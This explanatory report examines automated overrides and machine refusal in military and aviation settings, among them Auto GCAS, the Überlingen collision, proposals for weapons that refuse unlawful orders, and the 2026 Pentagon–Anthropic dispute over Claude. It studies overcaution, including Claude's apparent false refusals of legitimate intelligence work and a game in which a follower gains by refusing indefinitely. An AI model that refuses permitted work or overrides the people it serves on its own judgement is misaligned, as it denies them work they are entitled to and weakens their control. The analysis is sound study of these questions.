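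Palantir's new functions could make the original misunderstanding worse. Centcom staff assumed without good reason that Maven checked for stale intelligence. Now that it does some checking, they have a better reason to relax when it reports nothing. The Pentagon could test how far staff should rely on the new version by running it on the target list as it stood in February. If it flags the school and 20 other sites, staff could have examined all of them before the attack, but if it flags 600, they would probably have learned to click past the warnings, including the one about Minab.

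## A machine that overrides the pilot: automatic ground-collision avoidance

Targeting staff can click past a warning, and for decades fighter pilots could likewise ignore a cockpit alarm when they were about to hit the ground. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) goes further by taking control of the aircraft, flying it clear of the ground and returning control to the pilot.

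The system is meant to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often after fainting in a hard turn or losing track of which way is up. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. Earlier systems relied mainly on warnings. According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), these were not enough because false alarms taught pilots to distrust them, an unconscious pilot could not respond, and a conscious one might misread the warning or fly the wrong manoeuvre.

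### From prediction to pull-up

*Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009), a set of slides by the NASA engineer who managed the project, describes how the system works. The software continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. This path includes a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb. The software also scans a stored digital map of the terrain ahead and keeps the highest point at each distance to build a simple profile of the ground.

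The system compares the aircraft's recovery path with the terrain and does nothing while the path would clear the ground by a comfortable margin. When that margin has almost gone, the autopilot carries out the recovery manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is safe. Two arrows on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the intervention approaches, so an attentive pilot can see it coming and pull up first.

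Skoog's team measured the margin in seconds because a fixed height would not suit every dive. An aircraft descending at 9,400 feet a minute loses about 235 feet in 1.5 seconds, while one diving at 42 degrees and 800 miles an hour loses nearly 1,200. A height that left just enough room for the faster descent would trigger a needless pull-up in the slower one.

### Why it acts so late

The designers set three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. Under the first, the system manoeuvres only if there is reasonable certainty that this will not make the situation worse. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because a system that endangered pilots or interfered with their missions would be switched off. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone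 and Winiecki, 2024) states that operators in civil aviation often ignore or disable warning systems that bother them too much.

Test pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. These flights established the point after which a pilot would no longer regard an automatic pull-up as a nuisance. The system has to act between that point and the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground, a period called the "nuisance budget".

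This timing also solves a problem common to most overrides, which is how to distinguish a person who has made a mistake from one who has information the machine lacks. Aviation Today (2018) explains that a conscious pilot with his bearings would already have pulled up by the time Auto GCAS acts. Failure to do so is therefore good evidence that the pilot is unconscious or disoriented. An earlier intervention would override many pilots who were flying low on purpose.

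Pilots accepted this reasoning more readily than senior officials did. Skoog told Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* that pilots saw no point in staying in charge when they had split seconds left and no idea what was happening, and that they said, "Take me out of the loop."

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says that the system, which the company developed with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, has a pilot override function. Pilots can also switch it off in flight. The override resembles the veto during action in Patriot's automatic mode, except that Auto GCAS acts to save a life if nobody responds. Requiring the pilot's approval first would defeat the purpose, since the pilots who most need help cannot respond. Pilots who realise they are disoriented can also start a recovery themselves.

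### What the record shows

Engineers developed the technology over more than two decades on a test F-16, and in 1995 it saved that aircraft from a crash. The last round of flight tests by the Air Force's research laboratory produced over 1,600 automatic recoveries in about 141 flight hours, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. Crews flew very low to check for unwarranted activations, and on the final flight they saw none while flying low enough to kick up dirt from the desert floor.

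The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. Within four months it had saved two pilots, the programme's manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine. In the first case it pulled an aircraft out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. The F-35 received the system in 2019.

The number of aircraft and pilots saved has grown slowly. One Air Force Research Laboratory count listed ten aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin claims 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli branch repeated those figures in December 2026 when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy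 Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September that the US Navy is also about to install it on two types of jet.

The system has saved 12 aircraft in 12 years, or about one a year, and more than 600 American F-16s carry it. If each of them had pulled up needlessly once a year, needless pull-ups would have outnumbered saves by about 600 to one. If one in 600 of those pull-ups had caused a crash, the system would have destroyed as many aircraft as it saved. The designers were therefore right to prioritize avoiding false activations over avoiding missed collisions, even though a missed collision is much worse.

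The published totals count only saves. They leave out unwanted activations in service and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate. The often-quoted 98% is the share of past accidents that the designers expected the system to prevent. LeClair and colleagues, some of whom had tested the system on F-16s and F-35s, write that military users expect some nuisance activations because of technical limits and the demands of combat.

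The Air Force Safety Center reviews each claimed save, which can take up to three months, Asia Times reported. The center credits the system with saving three F-22 fighters, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one of those saves, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In the case they agree on, in 2020, a disoriented pilot had rolled almost upside down over Alaska and was heading for the ground at about 600 miles an hour. In a 2016 case, the pilot heard the alert and recovered on his own, so the system did not override him.

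The third F-22 was 4,520 feet above the Pacific in 2021, diving at about 800 miles an hour with its nose 42 degrees down. At that speed and angle, it would have hit the water in just under six seconds. Lockheed Martin lacked the data for its usual analysis because the F-22 version of the system works differently, though most people would consider this a save. The F-22 version uses a minimum altitude that the pilot sets beforehand and does not follow the terrain, so a pilot who sets that altitude badly could weaken the protection.

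Auto GCAS also depends on other equipment. On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16 disappeared off the island's east coast after its pilot reported that a computer fault had hidden his flight path and altitude. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that the aircraft did not have Auto GCAS because the older jets' analogue controls make it hard to install. But a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews (*F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？*, 2026) that the system could not have worked anyway if that computer had failed, because it gets its data from the computer.

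A month earlier, another Taiwanese pilot had fainted, and his aircraft had fallen from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before his wingman's repeated radio calls woke him. The wingman did the job of an automatic collision-avoidance system, and he had 14,000 feet of descent in which to do it. At low level, the wingman would probably have had time for one call at most.

### How pilots came to trust it

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots. The pilots' main concern was interference, and they accepted the system much more readily once they had seen that it rarely acted without cause. Flying with it and seeing it work reliably also helped, as did the arrows on the display. The manoeuvre was familiar because pilots are taught to roll level and pull up in the same way.

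These were test pilots with long experience of the system, and Skoog co-wrote the study, so the study was not an independent check on his project. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* looked at 142 operational F-16 pilots and found that those who considered the system useful were much more likely to use it. This finding is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the interviews.

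Pilots can also trust the system too much. Those who believe it will always save them may fly more aggressively, and the arrows that help them anticipate a pull-up also show how much closer to the ground they can go. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that Tucker Hamilton, the director of the F-35 tests, warned pilots not to use the system "as a crutch". Because the system acts late, pilots may be a little less tempted to depend on it, since few people would choose to rely on a rescue that begins a second or two before impact.

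### Überlingen: a machine and a controller disagree

Auto GCAS can conflict only with the pilot over control of the aircraft. By contrast, on the night of 1 July 2002, the crew of a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev over Überlingen in southern Germany had to choose between opposite instructions from a machine and a person. The Tupolev had 69 people aboard, many of them children, and a DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots was crossing its path at the same height, 36,000 feet.

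Both aircraft carried a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). The two sets exchange signals to coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS gives instructions but does not control the aircraft.

The controller responsible, in Zurich, was working two stations alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled his main telephone lines and part of his conflict warning system. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and phoned him repeatedly, but could not get through. The 2004 report by Germany's accident investigators reconstructed the last seconds.

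| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | DHL Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend, and they begin to do so | Level flight, with no instruction from the controller |
| 36 | TCAS gives the instruction to climb, but the crew keep descending | TCAS gives the instruction to descend, and the crew obey |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | The crew continue to descend |
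| 13 | The crew continue to descend | The crew radio that they are descending on TCAS's instruction, but the controller does not take it in |
| 8 | TCAS gives the instruction to climb faster | The crew continue to descend |

The collision killed all 71 people aboard both aircraft. On the Tupolev, a co-pilot had pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. A more senior pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down. The co-pilot questioned this and, seconds before the collision, repeated that the instruction was to climb. Like the officer on USS Vincennes who suggested that the contact was a commercial aircraft, he was right and his colleagues heard him, but the person in charge trusted another source more.

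The rules did not clearly forbid his superior's choice. The investigators found the international, national and company rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, although other passages supported the opposite view. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided because one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS.

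Either rule of precedence would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. If both had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. If both had obeyed only the controller, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. Instead, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, and both had been told to descend.

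In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets rules for air travel, clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew report that they are following TCAS, the controller stops directing them until they say the conflict is over. It made sense to prefer TCAS because it coordinates both aircraft and updates about once a second, while a controller's radar picture may be several seconds old and he can speak to only one crew at a time. Engineers later changed the software so that it more readily reverses its instructions when one crew is not following them.

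### Why command decisions are different

When Auto GCAS steers a pilot who has fainted away from a mountain, it does what the pilot already wants, whereas software that blocks a commander's strike on a truck prevents what the commander wants. The software may have detected something he missed, or it may be applying a different limit on acceptable civilian deaths. His failure to call off the attack does little to show which is true, because a well-informed commander might also have gone ahead.

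An armed force could try to develop an equivalent of the nuisance budget for strikes. It could simulate strikes in which civilians approach the target, record when experienced officers abort, and have a machine intervene only after nearly all of them would have done so. This might work when a clear video feed shows children entering a yard. Officers would probably disagree far more about when to abort a strike on a building with one militant and several families inside, leaving no agreed moment for the machine to act.

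Flying into a hillside is also unambiguously harmful, and the hillside doesn't move from its mapped position. An enemy can move or disguise a launcher, or park it beside a clinic if they know that a machine blocks strikes there. A pilot usually loses one pass to a needless pull-up, but needlessly blocking a strike may let the launcher fire.

Preventing friendly fire comes closest to ground-collision avoidance, because the operator also wants to prevent it and almost everyone agrees on what counts as failure. But an automatic block would still need reliable data. The British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 did not answer the query for a friendly code, so a block that depended on that answer would not have saved it. Similarly, a block on strikes against schools would not have stopped the missiles at Minab, because the main American database listed the site as a military facility.

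A blocked strike is also harder to learn from than an automatic pull-up. After a pull-up, investigators can usually calculate from the flight data whether the aircraft would have hit the ground. If a machine stops an attack on a truck and the truck drives away, the attacking force may never find out what the truck was carrying.

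## Proposals for machines that refuse orders or report them

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley killed between 175 and 500 people, mostly old men, women and children, in the Vietnamese village of My Lai. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the killing from the air and landed several times to help the villagers. Calley told him to mind his own business. Thompson went to fetch civilians from a bunker himself, and told his crew to shoot the soldiers if they fired on him or the villagers.

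In *Military AI*, Probasco and Jang (2025) asked whether a drone could one day do what Thompson did. This was not possible when they wrote, but they thought it was increasingly plausible. Infantry units already trained with drones, and companies advertised software that could distinguish unarmed civilians from combatants.

### Tool, coach or enforcer

Probasco and Jang sort military AI by how much discretion it has over goals and how freely people can ignore it. A tool does a narrow job towards a goal someone else set. A coach weighs goals against each other and recommends which should come first. An alarm clock is a tool, even though it interferes with its owner's wish to sleep. A clock that recommended finding a job with a later start would be a coach. A system becomes an enforcer when people can no longer ignore it.

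| What the drone does over the village | What the commander can still do | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Relays video | Whatever he likes | Tool |
| Sends a message that the people look like civilians and the shooting should stop | Ignore the message | Coach |
| Records that he ignored the message and reports him to higher headquarters | Carry on, and answer for it later | Coach, with less freedom for the commander |
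| Threatens to shoot his soldiers | Give in or fight the drone | Enforcer |

One proposal compares the reporting drone to a sports coach who can pull a player off the field. But the report is an escalation channel and overrides nothing by itself. A commander who expects a report has a reason to stop before anyone reads it, and headquarters may read it in time to order him to stop. The killing at My Lai lasted long enough for the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson to land more than once, so a prompt report might have saved people. If a missile will hit a truck in twenty seconds, a report can only help the later investigation.

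The effect of a machine's report also depends on who receives it. The Army tried to cover up the My Lai massacre, and officers who want to hide a massacre can also suppress a drone's report of it. Suppressing the report would be harder if a copy went to lawyers outside the unit.

A commander could also ignore the coach drone or shoot it down. Probasco and Jang ask whether soldiers should then lose the ability to ignore the drone, but they do not recommend this. They say it is unclear whether an enforcer would reduce harm to civilians. An armed drone that mistook enemy fighters for villagers would threaten its own side's soldiers during a battle.

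### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked on a more limited form of machine refusal, in which an autonomous weapon withholds fire. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a separate software module, the governor, that intercepts the planning software's commands. Programmers write the law of war and the rules of engagement into it as constraints in formal logic. When the governor intervenes, it warns the operator that the attack may break a constraint and notifies the planning software, which can then make a different plan.

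Suppose one constraint forbids large bombs within 200 metres of a clinic. The planning software proposes such a bomb for the truck in the walled yard, and the governor blocks it. The software can then propose a smaller weapon or a delay until the truck leaves. This is more useful than a bare refusal, which would leave the operator to guess what was wrong.

The governor restricts only the weapon it is built into. It would not have stopped Calley, and a commander whose drone refuses to fire can still send an aircraft with a crew. Arkin wanted to influence soldiers as well. He told the technology writer Paul Hyman that a message would go to military lawyers for later review, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) also presents a prototype that would advise people about their responsibility before a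 mission began.

Arkin and colleagues built and demonstrated a prototype of the governor. A demonstration can show that software can apply written constraints to a situation, but not how often a drone would detect a clinic through dust or detect one that was not there. Arkin told Hyman that he received little or no feedback from the Pentagon, though it kept talking to him. He said in an interview with Robohub that his group has also adapted the idea for health care.

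### Weapons that recognise a red cross

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have proposed a narrower safeguard that leaves people to apply most of the law of war. Software in the weapon would avert attacks on protected symbols and sites, and on people who signal surrender. Galliott calls this "minimally-just" autonomy in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*. He argues that fears about speculative AI have held back improvements to the weapons that armed forces already use.

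A missile with a camera might, for example, detect a red cross on the roof during its final approach and steer into an empty field. The officer who ordered the attack may have made an honest mistake hours earlier, and the camera would show the target just before impact. At Minab the software would have had to recognise a school from the air, because few schools carry a protective emblem.

An enemy who knows about the software can paint a red cross on an ammunition depot. To counter such misuse, *A next generation protective emblem* proposes an emblem that sensors can detect at several frequencies, with encryption and authentication to show that the signal is genuine. This would be harder to forge than a painted cross, but a genuine signal does not prove that the building underneath is a hospital, and soldiers who capture an ambulance may capture its transmitter too. Both sides would also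 have to trust whoever issued the codes. A clinic with a broken transmitter still has legal protection, so a missing signal could not count as permission to attack.

Another reply is to make the refusal temporary, so that the weapon breaks off the attack and a person examines the symbol before anyone tries again. Most armed forces could tolerate the hour an enemy would gain by painting a cross on a depot, but not the same delay if the cross were on a launcher about to fire.

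A hospital with a genuine emblem can still lose its protection if soldiers fire from it, normally after they ignore a warning. The narrow plan avoids most legal judgement but still needs someone to handle this exception.

### Refusing an unlawful order

In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard argue that machines should examine human orders and refuse the bad ones. They start from customary international law, which already requires every combatant to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, meaning those an ordinary person would immediately recognise as criminal.

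Countries differ on when a soldier may refuse an order. First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 because he believed the war was illegal. An American court would not let him argue this, and he left the service with the worst administrative discharge an officer can receive. In 2005, a German court upheld a major's freedom of conscience and acquitted him of refusing to work on a NATO computer project that might have supported the same war. German soldiers may also refuse orders that violate human dignity or serve no military purpose. If programmers copied each country's rules into its machines, an American machine would obey some orders that a German one would refuse.

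Grimal and Pollard propose a common test, which draws on both approaches. The machine would work through these checks, repeating most of them as circumstances changed:

1. Is the order authentic?
2. Is the target military, would the harm to civilians be excessive, and has the attacker taken all practicable precautions?
3. Does the order comply with other treaties, the customs of war and the armed force's own rules, and does it appear to come from revenge or fear?

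If the order fails a check, the machine can respond in one of three ways. In "passive refusal", it tells the person who gave the order what is wrong and allows a similar order. In "active refusal", it rejects the order at once but allows similar ones. In "preventative refusal", it rejects the order and blocks similar ones.

In one of their scenarios, a robot soldier receives instructions to obtain information "by any means necessary". It should first ask what the phrase means. If nobody can answer, it must still refuse to torture anyone, even where national doctrine permits it, because national rules may tighten international obligations but not loosen them. They also argue that commanders will sometimes have a legal duty to use such systems, since the law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target.

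The objection that legal judgement is hard to code applies most strongly to the second check. ICRC (2026) stresses that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions presuppose attention to the specific context. Grimal and Pollard reply that programmers can assign values to both people and objects. They admit that this is controversial and cite the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, who holds that military advantage and civilian deaths cannot be compared as quantities. A programmer could enter the number of civilian deaths considered acceptable for destroying a bridge, but that number would be a policy choice, like the Israeli limits on civilian deaths per strike.

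A more modest reply is that a machine can be useful without settling the law, by flagging a legally relevant fact and prompting a second look. Grimal and Pollard suggest that their test might have saved Iran Air Flight 655 by detecting its identification signal. That signal was weak evidence by itself, but a machine could also have flagged that the aircraft was climbing, even though it could not have determined that the order to fire was unlawful.

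In Grimal and Pollard's most extreme case, a president orders a nuclear attack, and a submarine commander loses contact with headquarters after receiving the order. They choose passive refusal, "a word of caution, as opposed to an absolute rebuttal", over preventative refusal, because strategic decisions will stay with people. That seems right, since a false alarm in a machine that could block every launch would disarm the country. But it means the machine would lack the strongest form of refusal in the case where a wrong order would do the most damage. Their better practical point is that the check should be as high in the chain of command as possible, because recalling an order becomes much harder once it has gone to several launch sites.

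### The disobedience game

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) uses guide dogs, which learn to refuse a command to cross the road when a car is coming, as a model for machines. A guide robot would have a standing aim of keeping its handler safe, and would work out what the handler currently wants. It would then infer the handler's plan, check it against both aims and, if there is a conflict, suggest an alternative, ask a question or override the command. Inferring the plan lets the robot object early: if the next turn is safe but the route ends at a crossing the handler cannot manage, the robot can propose another route before they set off.

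*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide dog's problem mathematically. A leader proposes an action, and a follower obeys or disobeys. If the follower disobeys, nothing changes. An action may reach the leader's goal, harm the leader or do neither. The follower can tell all three kinds apart, but the leader can only tell which actions reach the goal.

The table gives each player's payoff in one round, with the leader's first. The follower's payoffs come from the version of the game meant for training software.

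| Proposed action | Follower obeys | Follower disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Harms the leader | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Does neither | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |

The solution works backwards from the follower's choice. If a proposal is harmful, the follower gets 1 for disobeying and −1 for obeying, so it disobeys. In the other two rows it gets 0 for obeying and −1 for disobeying, so it obeys. The leader can predict these choices, so it proposes an action that reaches the goal if one is available, and gets 1. Otherwise, every proposal gives the leader 0, because the follower blocks the harmful ones. The leader therefore loses nothing by giving the follower the final say. The follower also needs no reward for reaching the goal, so designers could train it on safety alone.

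Longer games contain "safety traps", positions in which no available action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another trap. The follower earns a point each time it blocks a harmful action, so it would gain from staying in these traps for ever. An armed force that scored its software by the number of bad strikes it stopped would create a similar incentive. In the game, the leader can avoid the trap by insisting on actions that reach the goal, because the follower loses a point each time it refuses one.

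The game differs from targeting in one important respect. In the game, an action that reaches the goal is never harmful, whereas one bomb can destroy a rocket launcher and kill the family next door. The harm in the game also falls on the leader, who would thank the follower for preventing it, but a commander who wants a strike may not thank a machine for preventing harm to civilians. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that their environment never changes and that real AI systems make mistakes.

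### False refusals

The game can be extended to a follower that is unsure whether a proposal is harmful and assigns probability p to harm. On average, disobeying is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and obeying is worth −p, so disobeying is better when p is above one third. With these payoffs, a machine would block many orders that it rated as probably harmless.

The threshold depends on the loss from a false refusal. If that loss is c instead of 1, the follower should disobey when p is above c/(2 + c). For a parked truck that the commander can attack an hour later, c might be 0.25, and the machine should refuse when the chance of harm is above 11%. For a missile heading towards a ship, c might be 8, and it should refuse only above 80%. These values are invented, but a designer would have to choose values like them before the battle, and would thereby decide how much risk soldiers should bear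 to protect civilians.

Even an accurate machine would produce many false refusals if unlawful orders are rare. Suppose that 10 orders in 10,000 are unlawful, and that the machine catches nine of them but wrongly refuses 1% of the lawful ones, which is about 100. Only one refusal in twelve is correct, and officers will soon learn to expect a mistake. If each refusal causes a minute's delay, that may be worth accepting before a strike on a building, but probably not in a firefight.

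Grimal and Pollard answer that a system that can only refuse does less damage when it fails than one that can start an attack. This is true for the people who would be attacked, but a ship whose defences refuse to fire is left exposed. They also compare their system to an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, which corrects a pilot's error, and note that a malfunctioning one led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. An order to attack also has no clear last moment for a system to intervene, as there is when ground-collision avoidance stops an aircraft from crashing.

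Very little of this work has involved tests on military tasks. Arkin's groups built prototypes, but the demonstration of the governor gives no error rate for combat. Probasco and Jang's drone is imaginary, Grimal and Pollard work through hypothetical scenarios, and Hornig and Mirsky analyse a game. Critics doubt that machines can reliably tell a combatant from a civilian or from a soldier who is out of the fight. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* replies that this objection oversimplifies reliability as a measure. The reply is fair, but it also makes testing harder for advocates of refusal, since a machine that refuses correctly in a desert exercise may do much worse in a city.

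### Reasons and the last word

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that building a machine that refuses is easy, because it only has to ignore its user. They argue that a machine should justify its refusal with reasons that a person can contest, and that people should make the final decision in at least some cases. To override the machine, a person would have to show that they have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. If the machine refused on legal or ethical grounds, the person would also have to argue their case in a dialogue with it.

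Their position paper sorts refusals by whether a person may override them. Users may insist on a task that is unethical, illegal or dangerous only to themselves. In an emergency, they may also insist on one that would damage the machine. They may not insist on a task that endangers people around them, because those people have not agreed to the risk. A passenger rushing to hospital could make a robot taxi take an illegal U-turn, but not drive through a crowd.

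These rules contradict each other when applied to targeting. If a machine refuses a strike that would kill too many civilians, one rule allows the commander to override the refusal by accepting liability, because the strike is illegal, and another forbids it, because the strike endangers other people. Nearly every strike endangers somebody other than the commander, so no armed force would accept a ban on overriding all such refusals. The permission to insist on illegal acts is worse, because accepting liability for a war crime does not make it lawful. One solution would be to let the commander override the machine on disputed facts, such as whether the pipes are launch tubes, but to send disputed points of law to an officer who is not involved in the attack.

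Transferring liability to the person who overrides a refusal gives him a reason to think first. It does not settle who is responsible when he accepts a mistaken refusal and a launcher he could have destroyed is used to kill people the next day.

Australian law protects a soldier who obeyed an unlawful order if he did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that it was unlawful. If software had checked the order and found no problem, he could cite that in his defence. The defence would be much weaker if the software had flagged a problem and he went ahead. Walker-Munro, in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, argues that soldiers keep the duty to disobey when an autonomous system is involved. They must therefore be able to question its reports and check them against other surveillance, because its past reliability does not guarantee that it is right this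 time. On that view, a clean result from the software is evidence about the order but does not make it lawful.

### Watching the soldiers

A drone that reports violations has to watch every unit, including those that commit none. Probasco and Jang see this as part of a long decline in the independence of field units, which began when navies put radios on warships and has continued with live video of combat. They expect Russian and Chinese leaders to be particularly interested in systems that let them rely less on junior officers whose training or judgement they doubt.

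The same equipment can enforce bad orders. Grimal and Pollard mention that some states may program machines to make sure soldiers follow certain orders. Thompson defied an officer at My Lai, so a drone that reported disobedience would have reported him.

Probasco and Jang reply that a coach may support soldiers' independence by giving them better information and leaving the decision to them. They also ask whether a soldier who consents to deploy with an AI overseer has exercised agency, but consent means little when he has been ordered to go. Limiting the reports seems more promising. An armed force could restrict them to suspected war crimes and send them to lawyers, as in Arkin's plan, so that a soldier's superiors could not search the recordings for careless remarks. The drone would still record those remarks, and a later government could change the limits.

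### Challenging a commander without stopping him

Some proposals aim to improve the commander's reasoning before he issues an order, without giving the machine power to refuse or report the order. Probasco and Jang count the REASON software for intelligence analysts as an early coach of this kind.

Software could also help with planning. Under a 2023 US Army handbook, a commander who is extremely short of time may have his staff develop only one course of action. Software could draft a second from data on terrain, weather and available forces, giving him an alternative to compare. It could also draw diagrams of how each plan might unfold. According to the handbook, commanders usually begin to leave out important guidance as an operation goes on and they tire. A smartwatch could track sleep, heart rate and slowing reactions, and suggest that a commander rest or ask a colleague to check his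 plan.

This approach avoids several of the objections to machine refusal. The software cannot block a justified strike and does not have to determine what is lawful. The commander still decides, so responsibility is clearer. But a ranked list of plans can lead to automation bias, and the second plan may rely on the same faulty data as the first. A fatigue monitor raises the problem of surveillance again. Commanders may not wear the watch if their superiors can read its data, so the data would have to stay on the device.

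It can also be hard to tell when a challenge becomes pressure. Probasco and Jang imagine a system that assesses soldiers' mental state and adjusts its messages to suit, and they ask whether a humanlike voice would make people less willing to ignore its advice. A commander who gives in to a persuasive machine is still formally free to decide. An armed force could test for this pressure by giving commanders both sound and flawed plans, with and without the software, and counting how often they abandon each kind. If they abandoned both kinds more often with the software, it would be making them more hesitant without improving their judgement.

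A commercial language model could do much of this work, though its supplier's rules may make it refuse some requests. Advice that a commander can ignore would mainly help commanders who want to make the right decision. Thompson told Calley in person that the villagers appeared to be civilians, but this did not change Calley's actions.

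## The dispute over Claude and who sets a model's refusals

Commercial language models already decline some requests, and in 2026 these refusals became part of a legal dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Two federal courts then reached opposite results under different laws.

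### Two limits and a deadline

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Its terms of use permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but had always contained the two limits. That autumn, while negotiating a wider deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction, and Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits.

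On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If he refused, Hegseth would either label the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. In early March the Pentagon applied the label under two separate laws and ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

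The ban on lethal autonomous warfare did not cover every use of Claude in targeting. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an opinion of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes a Claude that "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches a weapon. On that description, Claude could still rank targets for a commander, as Maven did before the Minab strike, because a person would approve each one. But a trained refusal can also affect decision-support systems, for example when a model declines to summarise an intercepted message that an analyst needs.

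### A contract term, a refusal and a new model

Much of the argument ran together a limit in a contract, a model's own refusal and a supplier's power to change the model.

| | Who imposes it | When it takes effect | What the Pentagon can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Anthropic, in negotiations | Before anyone uses the model | Negotiate, or buy from someone else |
| Machine refusal | Anthropic, through training | When a user makes a request | Rephrase, use another tool, or ask for a different model |
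| Change to the model | Anthropic, by training a replacement | When the Pentagon installs it | Test the replacement and reject it |

A contract term restrains people but does not change how the software behaves. According to Lin's order, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms on the Pentagon's systems and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. An officer who ignored the terms would have put the Pentagon in breach of contract, but Claude might well have done what the officer asked.

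Trained refusals did stop some work. The D.C. Circuit wrote that this had happened to government users "on more than one occasion". In 2025 Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model suit the agency's work, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. PJ Media reports that the appellate record also describes refusals of requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic developed Claude Gov to handle more of this work. (PJ Media's article repeats a mistaken report about which judge wrote the majority opinion, so its details deserve some caution.)

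These look like false refusals, since intelligence analysts have to read about violence. The remedy was a different model, Claude Gov, and none of these accounts mentions an officer who could overrule a refusal when it happened. Claude Gov probably still refused some requests. Özden (2026) infers in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* that it would refuse less often than the commercial model, and that its remaining refusals would most likely concern the two prohibited uses.

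The Pentagon's greatest worry was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made this claim in the four-page memorandum that justified the label. Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model does not change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic must train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it. The government did not rebut this evidence in California and backed away from the claim.

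The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the appeals court's majority still thought the fear of interference was reasonable, because Anthropic might change Claude's design. Both courts could be right about the technology, since Anthropic cannot alter a running model but could train the next one to refuse whatever the contract forbids. An armed force that wants to keep up will eventually install that next model. The Pentagon guards against such refusals with its own testing.

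### A telephone call to the supplier

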